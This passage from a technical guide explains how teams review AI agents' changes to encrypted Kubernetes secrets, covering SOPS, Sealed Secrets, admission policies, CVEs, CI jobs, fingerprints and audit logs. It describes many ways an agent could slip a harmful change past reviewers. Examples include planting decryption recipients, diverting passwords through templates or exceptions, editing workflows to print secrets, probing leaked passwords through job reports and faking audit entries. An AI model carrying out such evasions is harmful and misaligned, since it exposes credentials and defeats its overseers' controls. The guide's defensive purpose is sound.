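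| `.sops.yaml` | New files get different recipients. Existing files keep theirs until someone updates them. |
| `name` and `namespace` | The decrypted value goes to a different Secret. |

Because `sops updatekeys` keeps the data key, a new recipient can also read every earlier version in Git that SOPS encrypted with that key. A team that wants to give a new colleague only the current password should replace the data key first.

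The name of a recipient is also only a label. In files encrypted with age, the encrypted copy of the data key doesn't show whose key opens it, so an author who has the data key could put Alice's public key above a copy that only an attacker can open. Alice can test her own entry by trying to decrypt the file, but a false entry for a backup key that nobody uses could go unnoticed for years.

The reviewer should also check the unencrypted parts for misplaced credentials. If the encryption pattern covers only `data` and `stringData`, SOPS will leave any password in an annotation unencrypted.

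In a SealedSecret, some changes work only if the ciphertext changes as well:

| SealedSecret field | What a change means |
|---|---|
| `name` or `namespace` | Under strict scope, the old ciphertext stops working. If the ciphertext changed too, someone sealed a value for the new place. |
| Scope annotation | The old ciphertext stops working here as well. A wider scope lets people reuse the new one elsewhere. |
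| Names under `encryptedData` | The program may receive an existing value under a different name. |
| `template` | The resulting Secret gets a different type, label or annotation, and the ciphertext stays valid. |

Some clusters run a program that copies any Secret with a certain annotation to other namespaces. In such a cluster, an agent could add the annotation to the template of `db-creds`, and the program would copy the password out of `payments` despite the strict scope.

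An ExternalSecret has no ciphertext, so every change to it can take effect immediately:

| ExternalSecret field | What a change means |
|---|---|
| `secretStoreRef` | The operator uses a different store, perhaps with a different identity, and different people may control the value. |
| `remoteRef.key` and `property` | The program receives a different credential. |
| `version` | A new number delivers a value that the reviewer can't see. Without the field, the Secret follows the current version. |
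| `dataFrom` | The cluster may receive entries that the file doesn't name. |
| `target` | The value goes to a different object or into an existing one. |
| `template` | The operator combines the value with other text or passes it to a function. |

Red Hat has added an optional setting, `UnsafeAllowGenericTargets`, that lets an ExternalSecret write values into objects other than Secrets in the same namespace. The setting depends on a pre-release feature. In a cluster where it is enabled, an agent's change could write the "payments" password to a ConfigMap, which more people can usually read. A reviewer therefore needs to check the kind of target as well as its name.

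### Turning the checklist into rules

Reviewers get tired and miss lines, so it makes sense to let a program check whatever it can. For SOPS, these checks fit naturally in continuous integration, the automated jobs that a Git host runs on each pull request. A job can read the recipients in every encrypted file under `payments/` and fail if any key doesn't belong to the cluster, Alice or Bob.

SOPS lists age keys, PGP keys and each cloud provider's keys separately, so a job that checks them against an allowed list would miss an added PGP key if it read only the `age` list. The job also has to read the allowed list from the main branch. If it read the list from the agent's branch, the agent could add a key to the file and to the list in the same pull request.

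GitHub's code owners can protect the list and the job. A file named `CODEOWNERS` assigns paths to people or teams, and the repository can require their approval:

```
/.sops.yaml    @acme/security
/payments/     @acme/payments
/stores/       @acme/platform
/policies/     @acme/platform
/.github/      @acme/security
```

The last line also covers the `CODEOWNERS` file itself if the team keeps it in that folder. Code ownership depends on a file's path, not its contents, so if an agent puts a new SecretStore in `/payments/`, the payments team can approve it without the platform team.

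Kubernetes admission policies check an object's contents when it reaches the cluster and can reject it. ValidatingAdmissionPolicy is built into Kubernetes and uses short expressions in a language called CEL. Kyverno and Gatekeeper are separate programs that the Kubernetes API server calls over the network. Teams write Kyverno's rules mostly in YAML and Gatekeeper's usually in Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent (OPA).

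An admission policy rejects a bad object only after the merge, so the repository and the cluster will differ until someone fixes the file. It also can't check SOPS recipients when Flux decrypts the files, because Flux removes the `sops` section before it applies the Secret. The recipient check therefore has to run on the repository.

Permissions in the secret store still restrict access if the other checks fail, provided that the store can distinguish requests from different namespaces. Astronomer, a software company, documents several arrangements for External Secrets Operator. In the default, all namespaces share one identity, and in the strictest, each namespace has its own store and permissions. Under the default, only the admission policy prevents `payments` and `payroll` from using each other's secrets.

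### A rule for the "payments" change

Appvia's *AWS External Secrets* describes a Kyverno rule for a platform where all namespaces share a ClusterSecretStore. In a cluster called `dev`, the namespace `frontend` may use `dev/frontend/SECRETS/api-token` and anything under `dev/global/SECRETS`, but not `dev/backend/SECRETS/db`.

A simpler rule would suit the "payments" example: *every ExternalSecret must list its keys individually, and each key must begin with the name of the ExternalSecret's own namespace and a slash.* In a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, the expression could look like this:

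```
has(object.spec.data) && !has(object.spec.dataFrom) &&
object.spec.data.all(d,
  d.remoteRef.key.startsWith(request.namespace + "/"))
```

The first line requires individual entries and forbids bulk selection. The rest tests every key. Without the slash, the `payments` namespace could also use the keys of a namespace called `payments-archive`. The policy also needs a binding, a second object that makes Kubernetes refuse violations.

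The rule gives these results for different changes to the ExternalSecret `db-creds`:

| Proposed change | Result |
|---|---|
| The key `payments/db-app` becomes `payroll/db` | refused |
| A `dataFrom` search replaces the key | refused |
| The key `payments/db-app` becomes `payments/db-admin` | accepted |
| The key stays the same, but the store is a new SecretStore | accepted |
| `version` goes from 7 to 8 | accepted |
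| Someone replaces the password in the store | no object to check |

The rule accepts the administrator's password because the password's key begins with `payments/`. The team could allow only listed keys, but would then have to edit the policy for every new credential. Moving administrators' passwords to a separate prefix such as `admin/` takes less work and has the same effect in this case.

Changing the store is more dangerous, because an attacker's store could hold any value under `payments/db-app` and the diff would still show the usual key. The rule should also require `payments-store`, and a second rule should restrict who can create or edit SecretStores and which servers they can point to.

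Forbidding `dataFrom` would also block password generators, because an ExternalSecret refers to them through that field, so a team that uses generators would need an exception. Appvia's rule doesn't check entries that use only searches or generators. It also skips any ExternalSecret that names a store for each entry and none at the top, so an agent could write a valid file that the rule doesn't check. Appvia advises setting the same boundaries in AWS permissions, since Kyverno controls only what people declare in Kubernetes.

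### When the rule doesn't run

A correct rule can still fail to block anything. The *Kyverno End User Threat Model and Hardening Guide* (2026), by the security consultancy ControlPlane, finds that misconfiguration is often a greater risk than flaws in Kyverno's code.

The main example is `failurePolicy`, which determines what happens when Kyverno doesn't respond. With `Ignore`, Kubernetes accepts the object unchecked. An attacker can exploit this by overloading Kyverno, without breaking into it. With `Fail`, Kubernetes refuses the object, so a Kyverno outage can stop all new deployments. ControlPlane recommends `Fail` in production, with three copies of each Kyverno controller. Two other settings can apply `Ignore` to a rule even if nobody chose it for that rule, so a team should check the live configuration as well as the policy file.

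Teams often introduce a rule in audit mode, which records violations but doesn't block them. If nobody switches it to enforcement, the "payments" rule will report `payroll/db` and the operator will still deliver the password. Even after the switch, Kyverno doesn't block an existing object until someone changes or recreates it.

Kyverno can also exempt objects from a rule through a PolicyException, a feature that is off by default. If a team turns it on without limiting it to one namespace, people who can create exceptions in their own namespace may be able to exempt their files from review by the platform team. Kyverno then reports the check as skipped or even passed.

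With GitOps, these policies are usually files in a repository too. An agent could propose the forbidden key together with an exception for it, and the controller might have permission to apply both, so `/policies/` needs an owner outside the payments team. ControlPlane also suggests protecting important objects with ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which keeps working when Kyverno is down or someone has tampered with it.

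### Flaws in the software behind the fields

Even a reviewer who reads every field correctly depends on the controller to respect them. Several flaws in Sealed Secrets and External Secrets Operator broke that assumption. The numbers below come from public advisories, which score severity from 0 to 10 under a system called CVSS:

| Flaw | Software | Severity | Privileges the attacker needs | Affected versions | Fixed in |
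|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22728 | Sealed Secrets | 4.9, medium (CVSS 3.1) | high | all before 0.36.0 | 0.36.0 |
| CVE-2026-22822 | External Secrets Operator | 8.8, high (CVSS 3.1) | low | 0.20.2 to before 1.2.0 | 1.2.0 |
| CVE-2025-62159 | External Secrets Operator, BeyondTrust provider | 8.7, high (CVSS 4.0) | none | 0.10.1 to 0.19.2 | 0.20.0 |

CVSS versions 4.0 and 3.1 can score the same flaw quite differently. A later flaw, CVE-2026-34984, scores 7.1 under version 4.0 and 6.5 under version 3.1, so the small gap between 8.8 and 8.7 is not meaningful.

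*GHSA-465p-v42x-3fmj* (OSV, 2026) describes CVE-2026-22728, a flaw in the Sealed Secrets re-encryption service. The service took the scope of its output from annotations in the submitted file's template, which the sender could edit. An attacker with access to the service could turn someone else's strictly scoped secret into a cluster-wide one and then read it. The severity score is moderate because the attacker needs high privileges, but an agent that re-encrypts files for its team already has access to the service, so the risk to that team may be higher than moderate.

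GitLab's *CVE-2026-22822* (2026) describes a template function, `getSecretKey`, that could fetch Secrets from other namespaces using the operator's permissions. The maintainers had added it for one secret store and removed it in version 1.2.0. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22822*, an attacker needs a valid account in the cluster. Red Hat rates the flaw "Important", and SUSE rates it critical.

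*CVE-2025-62159.* The operator's code for BeyondTrust, a commercial secret store, read Kubernetes Secrets without checking the namespace or the type of store, which allowed access to Secrets in other namespaces, according to *CVE-2025-62159* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The "none" in the table comes from the scoring in Chainguard's *CGA-cxgh-wmh5-cwp4* (2025). It probably overstates how easily the flaw could be exploited, because the suggested workaround restricts SecretStore settings, and creating a SecretStore normally requires permission.

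External Secrets Operator has had similar problems since. *CVE-2026-34984 Detail*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes another template function, `getHostByName`, that could leak fetched values through DNS lookups. An attacker needed only low privileges to exploit the flaw, which the maintainers fixed in version 2.3.0. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42875* (May 2026) reported that a SecretStore could use certificate data from a ConfigMap in another namespace. This flaw has a lower severity score, 5.4, because it doesn't directly expose the data. Version 2.4.0 fixes it.

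The Sealed Secrets flaw is the strongest evidence against relying on readable fields alone. Even if the file in the repository correctly specified strict scope, an attacker could send an altered copy straight to the controller, so there might be no pull request to review. A reviewer who had read the scope field correctly would then be wrong about who could read the password.

The flaws in External Secrets Operator are mixed evidence. To use `getSecretKey` through GitOps, an attacker had to put it in a template, where a reviewer could see it. NVD's workaround for older versions also relies on readable text, using a policy engine to refuse any ExternalSecret that contains the function. A team that follows this advice should also check templates in ConfigMaps, which a rule for ExternalSecrets alone would miss. INCIBE's workaround for the BeyondTrust flaw is also a policy on readable fields.

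Before the advisory, though, few reviewers would have known that `getSecretKey` ignored the namespace boundary. A rule that blocks dangerous functions can only cover those already discovered, whereas a rule that permits only plain substitution, such as `{{ .password }}`, would have blocked both `getSecretKey` and `getHostByName` in advance. Programs that need more complicated templates would require exceptions, but the restriction causes very little inconvenience for a typical database password.

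None of this justifies letting reviewers read the values, because someone who could see the "payments" password would have been no more likely to notice that another namespace could fetch it. The advisories show only that attacks were possible, not how often anyone carried them out, but they are a good reason to keep the controllers up to date. Many teams declare the controllers' versions in the same repository, so a reviewer or a scheduled job can check those too.

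## Whether a value can be checked by someone who does not read it

Even with good rules for the readable fields, a reviewer can't tell whether the ciphertext for "payments" contains the right password. A key holder can find out by reading a decrypted diff. If nobody should read the password, software can examine it and report a few facts, such as whether it logs in as `payments_app`. Most such checks need the plaintext at some point, so a badly designed one can leak the password.

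### Validation by the cluster

The simplest check under Sealed Secrets is `kubeseal --validate`, which checks whether the controller can decrypt a sealed file. According to the README, the command prints "unable to decrypt sealed secret" if the file is invalid. Comments in the controller code say this usually happens because someone encrypted the value with the wrong key or changed the name or namespace afterwards. Without validation, the team would discover either mistake only after the merge.

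Validation reveals very little about the password, because any value the controller can decrypt will pass. That includes an empty string, last year's password, the test database's password and a signing key that an attacker chose. Of the reviewer's five questions, validation helps only with where the value will be usable. Under strict scope, a pass shows that someone sealed the value for this name and namespace.

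The reviewer learns only whether the value passes, so the check exposes almost nothing. The check has to run against the right cluster, because a job connected to the test cluster will reject a correct production file.

With SOPS, a team can run `sops decrypt`, discard the output and check only whether the command succeeded. The command also verifies the file's message authentication code (MAC), but the machine that runs it needs a decryption key and could read the secret.

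### A protected job that compares two versions

An automated job with a decryption key can compare the old and new versions of a file and report the differences without printing any values. For the weak password that Alice would have rejected, its report might be:

```
username   unchanged
password   changed, 16 -> 12 characters, contains the service's name
```

For SOPS, the core of such a job is short. SOPS can read an encrypted file from standard input and extract one entry, so the plaintext never has to touch the disk:

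```
set -e
get() {
  git show "$1:payments/db-creds.yaml" |
    sops decrypt --filename-override db-creds.yaml \
      --extract '["stringData"]["password"]'
}
old=$(get "$MAIN_COMMIT")
new=$(get "$PR_COMMIT")
if [ "$old" = "$new" ]; then echo "unchanged"
else echo "changed, ${#old} -> ${#new} characters"; fi
```

Without `set -e` in this script, two failed decryptions would produce two empty strings and the job would report "unchanged". The shell strips trailing line breaks from each value, so this version would miss a stray line break that stops "payments" from logging in. A production version should compare the exact bytes.

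The job can partly check whether this is the right credential. It can reject placeholders and empty values, check that a token has its provider's usual prefix, and compare the new password with the one in the test environment's file. It can't determine whether a plausible 16-character string came from a random generator or from an attacker, or what the database account is allowed to do.

A job that holds a key must not run any code from the proposed change. GitHub Security Lab explains that an attacker can hide malicious code in a new test, or in a package whose installation script runs before the build starts. In the script above, `git show` reads the proposed file only as data.

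In GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, a job triggered by `pull_request` takes its instructions from the workflow file in the proposed merge. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from these jobs when the change comes from a fork, a copy of the repository under another account. But agents often push branches to the team's own repository, where this protection doesn't apply, so an agent could edit the workflow file to print a secret.

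A `pull_request_target` job has access to secrets. Since December 2025, it has always taken its workflow file and checkout commit from the default branch (GitHub, *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). The job is still dangerous if it fetches the proposed code and runs it. GitHub's standard checkout step now blocks fetching a fork's code in these jobs unless someone sets `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` (GitHub, 2026). This doesn't cover branches in the same repository, so reviewers still need to check whether the job ever executes the code it checked out, a question from GitHub's *securely using pull request target*.

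An agent that can push branches might add a workflow that requests the key. The team should therefore store the key in a GitHub environment, which can be set to release secrets only to jobs that run from chosen branches.

Build caches are a less obvious route. Until June 2026, some jobs that outsiders could influence could also write to the default branch's cache, and a trusted job could later load and run what they wrote. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes the fix, which makes the cache read-only for triggers that people can set off without write permission. A decryption job needs few programs, so it can run without a cache.

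Even if the job treats a proposed file as data, the file can affect which servers SOPS contacts. Its `sops` section may contain the address of a Vault server, and by default SOPS will contact any server listed there. An attacker who lists their own server might receive the job's Vault token. The environment variable `SOPS_HC_VAULT_ALLOWLIST` limits which Vault servers SOPS may contact, and a team that doesn't use Vault can set it to `none`.

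A report of "unchanged" can confirm an attacker's guess. Suppose an agent knows a password from an old leak and wants to know whether "payments" still uses it. The agent encrypts the leaked password, opens a pull request and reads the report. If the job reports "unchanged", the leaked password still works. Testing this password takes one attempt, and guessing a four-digit PIN would take at most 10,000. The team can reduce this risk by showing reports only to reviewers and limiting how often the job runs.

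Sealed Secrets fits this method less well because the job would need a backup of the private keys, which gives up the tool's main advantage for one comparison.

### Logging in with the new credential

A live test uses the credential against the real service, which can answer the question that matters most for "payments": whether the password works, and for which account. Continuing the script above, a test for PostgreSQL could look like this:

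```
export PGPASSWORD="$new"
psql -w -h db.internal -U payments_app -d payments -c "
  SELECT current_user, rolsuper, rolcreaterole,
         has_table_privilege('accounts', 'DELETE') AS can_delete
  FROM pg_roles WHERE rolname = current_user"
```

The output contains no password:

```
 current_user | rolsuper | rolcreaterole | can_delete
--------------+----------+---------------+------------
 payments_app | f        | f             | t
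```

The account isn't an administrator and can't create other accounts, but it can delete rows from `accounts`. The reviewer can now ask whether "payments" needs that right. They wouldn't have known to ask if they had seen only ciphertext or a name in a secret store. The query checks only the privileges listed in it, so a complete test needs a list of what the account should and shouldn't be able to do.

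Live tests are also good at catching a planted token that works but belongs to someone else. If an attacker gives "payments" a storage token for their own Amazon account, the token will pass every format check. Amazon's harmless `get-caller-identity` request returns the account number behind a credential. A job can compare that number with the company's account number and fail if they differ.

The test has to take the server's address from the protected branch. If the address comes from the proposed file, an attacker can change it so that the test sends the password to their own server.

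A successful login doesn't always show that the password is correct, because some database servers accept any password from certain network addresses. The job should therefore also try a wrong password and check that the login fails. A database may also accept connections only from the cluster, so a login test run on GitHub's servers could fail even if the password works for "payments".

Timing is harder to get right because a PostgreSQL account has only one password at a time. To test a new password before the merge, the team must first set it in the database, and "payments" can then no longer open new connections with the old one. Alternating between two accounts avoids this. While "payments" runs as `payments_a`, the team sets and tests a new password for `payments_b`, and the merge then switches the service to `payments_b`.

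The job could also help an attacker guess passwords, because an agent can propose one guess after another and see whether each login succeeded. Hard-coding the account name in the script and stopping after a few failures limit this, though repeated failures may lock the real account.

A live test can't check a key that signs login tokens, because there is nothing to log in to.

### Fingerprints from the issuer

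Sometimes a trusted program creates a password and an agent only copies it into the repository. The reviewer then wants to know whether the agent delivered the same password. The program can publish a fingerprint, a short string calculated from the password, and a protected job can decrypt the agent's file and calculate the fingerprint again. If the two fingerprints match, the agent delivered the password that the program chose, which a format check or login can't show.

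A plain hash such as SHA-256 is the obvious fingerprint, and it is safe for long random values. It fails for weak ones, because anyone can hash every possibility and look for a match. An eight-digit code has 100 million possibilities. At a billion guesses a second, which a good graphics card can exceed, trying all of them takes

10⁸ ÷ 10⁹ = 0.1 seconds.

The same calculation for other values shows how much depends on randomness:

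| Value | Possibilities | Time at a billion guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| eight digits | 10⁸ | 0.1 seconds |
| one of 100,000 words and one of 100 years, like `payments2026` | 10⁷ | 0.01 seconds |
| 8 random letters and digits | 62⁸ ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | about 2.5 days |
| 32 random letters and digits | 62³² ≈ 2.3 × 10⁵⁷ | about 10⁴¹ years |

Mixing a public random string, or salt, into the hash prevents attackers from computing a table of hashes in advance, but they can still try every code with that salt. A deliberately slow hash helps more. At ten guesses a second, finding the eight-digit code would take up to 116 days on one machine, but less than three hours on a thousand machines.

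A keyed hash solves the problem by adding a secret key *k* that only the issuer and the checking job hold. The usual construction is HMAC, which applies an ordinary hash H twice:

HMAC(k, v) = H((k ⊕ a) ‖ H((k ⊕ b) ‖ v))

Here *a* and *b* are fixed public constants, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. An attacker who sees the fingerprint can still list all 100 million codes, but can't calculate any code's fingerprint without *k*. A random 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so guessing it is infeasible even when the code is weak.

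In its audit log, for example, Vault replaces most text values with an HMAC-SHA256 fingerprint, using a separate secret for each log destination. An authorised administrator can send Vault a candidate value, get its fingerprint and search the log for it. If a trusted program wrote the new "payments" password to Vault, a job could use the same function to check whether the agent's file contains that password. But Vault hashes only text, so if someone stores an eight-digit code as a number, the log will contain the code itself.

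The lookup function also needs protection, because an agent that can request fingerprints can submit one code after another without needing the key. At 1,000 requests a second, it would try every eight-digit code in about 28 hours.

Keyed fingerprints also reveal password reuse to anyone who can see them, because equal passwords produce equal fingerprints. Adding the credential's name to the input, as in HMAC(k, "payments/db-creds/password" ‖ v), hides reuse between different credentials and stops someone from presenting one credential's fingerprint as another's. The job should get the current fingerprint from the issuer, not from the pull request, because an agent could otherwise submit an old password with its old, valid fingerprint. A match doesn't show what privileges the password grants unless the issuer also records which account it belongs to.

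### Proofs about a ciphertext

Fingerprints require a job that can decrypt the value. Cryptographers have developed methods that, in principle, let a reviewer check a ciphertext without trusting anyone who has the key.

The simplest building block is a commitment. An issuer publishes a number that fixes a value without revealing it, and can later prove which value it was. A common version, the Pedersen commitment, uses a prime *p* and two public numbers *g* and *h*. For a value *v* and a random number *r*, the commitment is

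C = gᵛ · hʳ mod p,

where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. Take p = 23, g = 2, h = 3, v = 7 and r = 3. Then 2⁷ leaves 13, 3³ leaves 4, and 13 · 4 = 52 leaves 6, so C = 6. But v = 1 and r = 1 also give 2 · 3 = 6. Someone who sees only the 6 can't tell which value the issuer chose, so even an eight-digit code stays hidden, without any secret key. With a large enough prime, the issuer also can't find a second pair that fits, provided that nobody knows which power of *g* equals *h*.

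Whoever encrypts the value then has to prove that the ciphertext contains the committed value. *Practical Verifiable Encryption and Decryption of Discrete Logarithms* (Jan Camenisch and Victor Shoup, 2003) shows how to do this efficiently for a related problem, where the public number is y = gˣ and the encrypting party proves that a ciphertext contains the secret exponent *x*.

The proof builds on a simpler one, which shows only that the author knows *x*. With the same small numbers, let x = 7, so that y = 13:

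1. The author picks a random number, say 4, and sends t = 2⁴ = 16.
2. The reviewer replies with a random challenge, say c = 3.
3. The author sends s = 4 + 3 · 7 = 25, which becomes 3 because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.
4. The reviewer checks that 2ˢ equals t · yᶜ. Both sides leave 8.

The random 4 hides *x*. An author who didn't know *x* could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, a chance of 1 in 11 here and practically zero with numbers of realistic size. Camenisch and Shoup add a second equation about the ciphertext and require the same answer *s* to satisfy both, which shows that the encrypted number is the one used to compute *y*. Their method also lets the holder of the private key prove what a ciphertext contains without revealing the key.

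Such proofs would especially suit signing keys, many of which come in pairs whose public half has the form gˣ. The team could keep the approved public key in readable configuration and require the agent to prove that its ciphertext contains the matching private key. This would catch an attacker's key, which format checks and logins cannot do. For an ordinary password, the issuer would publish a signed commitment to the password, and a similar proof would show that the ciphertext contains the same password.

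Neither the format described in the Sealed Secrets cryptography notes nor the SOPS format includes a proof about the plaintext, and External Secrets Operator's references contain no ciphertext to prove anything about. General-purpose proof systems could in principle cover AES and RSA, but a team would have to translate the entire encryption into equations and maintain them. A protected job gives most teams the same answer with far less work. Proofs would be worth the effort mainly when the reviewer and the job's operator belong to organisations that don't trust each other.

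### Reviewing a key rotation

Key rotation is the hardest change to review, because a replaced password is easy to miss when every ciphertext is new. Spot checks don't help much. Suppose a pull request re-encrypts 200 files with three entries each, and one password has changed. Someone who compares the plaintexts of 20 randomly chosen entries has a 1 in 30 chance of finding it, while an automated job can quickly compare all 600.

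A safe procedure keeps the agent away from the ciphertext and then checks the result anyway:

1. Update the tools first, to get fixes such as the one for the scope-widening flaw in GitLab's *CVE-2026-22728* (2026).
2. Give the rotation its own pull request, with no new passwords, recipients or templates. If a recipient has to change, as after a leak, list that change separately for the reviewer.
3. Let a protected job re-encrypt the files from the main branch. The agent may request the rotation but supplies no ciphertext.
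4. Have a second job decrypt the old and new versions of every entry, and fail if any value differs or any entry is missing or new.
5. Compare the readable text as well. Apart from the ciphertexts and the encryption tool's own data, such as the MAC and the date, only the changes listed in step 2 should appear. For Sealed Secrets, this includes scope annotations inside the template.
6. Tie the approval to the exact commit that the jobs checked, and run them again after any further edit.
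7. If the old key leaked, replace the passwords afterwards in separate pull requests.

With SOPS, a job can follow all seven steps. With Sealed Secrets, the fourth step would require a copy of the private keys outside the cluster, so most teams should rely on the third instead. A commit from the protected job is good evidence that nobody replaced a value on the way. After the merge, a program in the cluster can compare keyed fingerprints of the resulting Secrets with those from before the merge. This detects a changed password only once it is live, but often before the next restart.

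The controller's re-encryption function can also help check a rotation that an agent has already prepared. According to the Sealed Secrets documentation, the function returns its input if the file already uses the newest key. A job can run it on the main branch's version of `db-creds`. If the same ciphertext comes back, the file didn't need re-encryption, so the new ciphertext in the agent's pull request must have another explanation. If a different ciphertext comes back, the result doesn't show whether the agent kept the old password.

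### Copies that no test can find

None of these methods can show who else knows the password. Suppose an agent seals a new "payments" password in two otherwise identical sessions, but in one of them the password also ends up in a transcript that an outsider can read. The plaintext is the same in both sessions, as are the results of validation, the login, the fingerprint and any proof about the ciphertext. A test that examines only the value therefore can't distinguish the two sessions.

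A search of published password leaks can show that other people have a value, but finding nothing doesn't show that nobody does. Reviewers can't tell from the value itself whether it has been copied. They need other evidence, such as records of what the agent read and where it sent data, and those records may be incomplete.

Re-encryption can't undo a leak either, as Bitnami warns, so the only repair is to make the leaked value useless.

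### Issuing the value again

A team that can't find out who knows a password can replace it with one that fewer people and programs have handled. An agent may propose that "payments" needs a new password, but a trusted job creates it after the approval. This brings the idea behind systems that issue credentials to teams that keep encrypted files in Git. With Sealed Secrets, the central step is small:

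```
new=$(openssl rand -hex 24)
printf %s "$new" | kubeseal --raw --cert sealing-cert.pem \
  --namespace payments --name db-creds
```

The first line creates 48 random characters. The second seals them for `db-creds` in `payments` and prints only the ciphertext. The job then sets the same password in the database and commits the sealed value. The job needs permission to do both, but it doesn't need a key that decrypts existing secrets.

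Having a trusted job generate and set the password removes more doubts than testing the agent's password, and takes less effort. The team knows that a random generator chose the value and that the agent never had it. The job, the database and the cluster still hold copies, so their logs and permissions matter, but those are far fewer places to check than if an agent session and everything connected to it were included. A live test is still worthwhile, because even a trusted job can set the password on the wrong account.

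Some credentials are hard to replace this way. A payment provider's token has to come from the provider, and a key that encrypts stored data can't simply be replaced, because the old data would become unreadable. The team may have to keep these existing values and check them with live tests or fingerprints. The job is also an attractive target, since whoever controls it can set production passwords.

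For a new "payments" password, the methods answer the reviewer's five questions as follows:

| Method | Right credential? | Right privileges? | Who chose it? | Who else knows it? | Where is it usable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation by the cluster | no | no | no | no | partly: the name and namespace under strict scope |
| Protected comparison job | partly: format and known mistakes | no | no | no | no |
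| Live test | yes, if the service requires a login | yes, for the privileges it tests | no | no | partly: from where the test runs |
| Keyed fingerprint | yes, if the issuer recorded the account | no | yes, if it matches a trusted issuer's | no | no |
| Verifiable encryption (in none of these tools) | yes, if the issuer recorded the account | no | yes, if the issuer signed the commitment | no | no |
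| New value from a trusted job | yes, if the job uses the right account | only if someone checks the account | yes, the job's random generator | partly: the agent never had it | partly: the name and namespace under strict scope |

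## What an agent can do with each kind of key, and what gets recorded

To find out who else has read a password, a team has to check who was able to read it and what the systems involved recorded, because testing the password can't show this. The evidence varies a lot between tools. Decrypting a file through Amazon's key management service (KMS) leaves a log entry with a name and a time, while decrypting it with a private key copied to a laptop usually leaves no record.

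The table lists the access rights an agent might have under the four approaches and, for each right, the control that best limits the harm or fills the gap in the record.

| Access right | What it permits | What record its use leaves | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing certificate | Sealing new values; reading nothing | None until someone commits the result | Approval by the owners of the credential files |
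| Sealing private key | Reading every value sealed with it, including those in old commits | None for decryption outside the cluster | One offline backup, and no other copies |
| age or PGP private key | Reading and changing every file encrypted to it, and reading old commits | None, unless the machine has SOPS auditing | Keeping the key off machines where agents run |
| KMS permission to decrypt | Recovering a file's data key, then reading and changing its values | One entry per call on AWS; none by default on Google Cloud | A separate identity for the agent, limited to certain files |
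| Read access to a secret store | Reading the entries that the store's policy allows | An entry per request in Vault, once auditing is on | A policy with narrow paths |
| Write access to a secret store | Replacing a production value without a commit | The same, with nothing in Git | Reserving this right for a trusted job |
| Permission to change references | Making the operator fetch and deliver a different value | A commit by the agent, then a store entry under another identity | A separate SecretStore for each namespace |
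| Permission to read Kubernetes Secrets | Reading the decrypted credentials, whichever tool delivered them | User, time and Secret, if the audit policy covers Secrets | No such permission for agents in production |

### Keys that work without a server

An agent that has only the sealing certificate can't read existing values, so there are no reads to record. It seals new values on its own machine, and the first record is the commit. That record is good enough if the agent commits under its own name.

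The Sealed Secrets controller also keeps a log. A sample log from EKS Workshop, a course on Amazon's Kubernetes service, contains an "Unsealed" event with the secret's namespace and name. This event confirms that the controller decrypted the file but doesn't show who read the resulting Secret. WrongSecrets' *Why Proper Handling of Sealed Secrets is Important?*, part of a security training project, counts this as a weakness because an auditor can't tell who accessed a sealed credential or from where.

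The sealing private key is much more dangerous, because a copy works outside the cluster, where its use isn't recorded. Copying the key may leave a record, but only if the person fetches it through the Kubernetes API while audit logging covers Secrets.

Backups of the key are easier to overlook. The EKS Workshop exercise exports the key pair to `/tmp/master-sealing-key.yaml` and warns that anyone who obtains the file can unseal all the SealedSecrets. An agent on the administrator's laptop might be able to read that file, and the cluster would not record the access. Administrators should make the backup on a machine where no agent runs, move it to offline storage and delete the local copy.

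If the key leaks, an administrator can label it as compromised and restart the controller, which then ignores the key, according to a guide by Weaveworks, a former GitOps company. The controller will no longer accept old ciphertext restored from the Git history, but it also can't decrypt current values sealed with that key, so the team needs to seal replacements promptly. Anyone who stole the key can still decrypt those values, so the team also has to replace the credentials themselves.

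A private key for age or PGP has the same weakness. Removing the agent's key from the current "payments" file doesn't change the old commits, so the agent's private key can still decrypt the versions of the file in them. If one of those versions contains a permanent token from the payment provider, that token is exposed until someone replaces it.

### Decryptions that SOPS logs itself

SOPS can record decryptions in a PostgreSQL database, whichever kind of key it uses. According to SOPS, an administrator creates the database and puts its address in `/etc/sops/audit.yaml`. Each time someone decrypts a file on that machine, SOPS records the time, the file and the username it ran under. The configuration file's location is fixed, and only root should be able to edit the file, because the maintainers don't want users to control the auditing. SOPS connects as a database role that can only add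 entries. The administrator should change the role's default password, `sops`.

This log covers only the machines that an administrator has configured, so a private key copied to any other computer can be used there without being logged. The log works well on a shared build server, where the team controls the root account, but is less useful on laptops, where many developers have root access.

If Alice starts an agent under her own account, the log will show the username `alice` for both her decryptions and the agent's. Running the agent under a separate operating-system account distinguishes them in the log and, with ordinary file permissions, stops the agent from reading Alice's private key.

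The entries are good leads but not proof. SOPS runs under an ordinary account and must read the database password from the configuration file, so an agent that can run SOPS could probably read the password too. The agent could then add false entries, although the role's permissions would stop it from deleting real ones.

### What a KMS records

With a KMS, there is no private key for an agent to copy. The original SOPS developers preferred this arrangement because, as SOPS explains, managing permissions is much easier than distributing keys. It also gives the team a log. When an agent decrypts a file through AWS, the process is:

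1. SOPS takes the encrypted data key from the file and sends it to the KMS in a `Decrypt` request.
2. The KMS checks whether the agent's identity may use the recipient key.
3. If so, it returns the data key, and AWS records the call in CloudTrail, its log of requests to AWS services.
4. SOPS decrypts the values on the agent's machine.

The fourth step leaves no entry in CloudTrail. If the file contains a username and three passwords, the log shows one call, and nobody can tell from it which values the agent looked at. AWS's *Decrypt* prints several sample entries. Shortened and adapted to "payments", one would look like this:

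```
"userIdentity":    { "userName": "payments-agent" },
"eventTime":       "2026-10-05T09:30:00Z",
"eventName":       "Decrypt",
"sourceIPAddress": "192.0.2.0",
"requestParameters": {
    "keyId": "arn:aws:kms:us-west-2:111122223333:key/1234abcd...",
    "encryptionContext": { "File": "payments/db-creds" }
}
```

AWS leaves the ciphertext and the plaintext out of the entry, so the log itself doesn't expose the data key.

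An agent that keeps the data key can read the file repeatedly without another call until someone runs `sops rotate`, so the number of entries is only the minimum number of readings.

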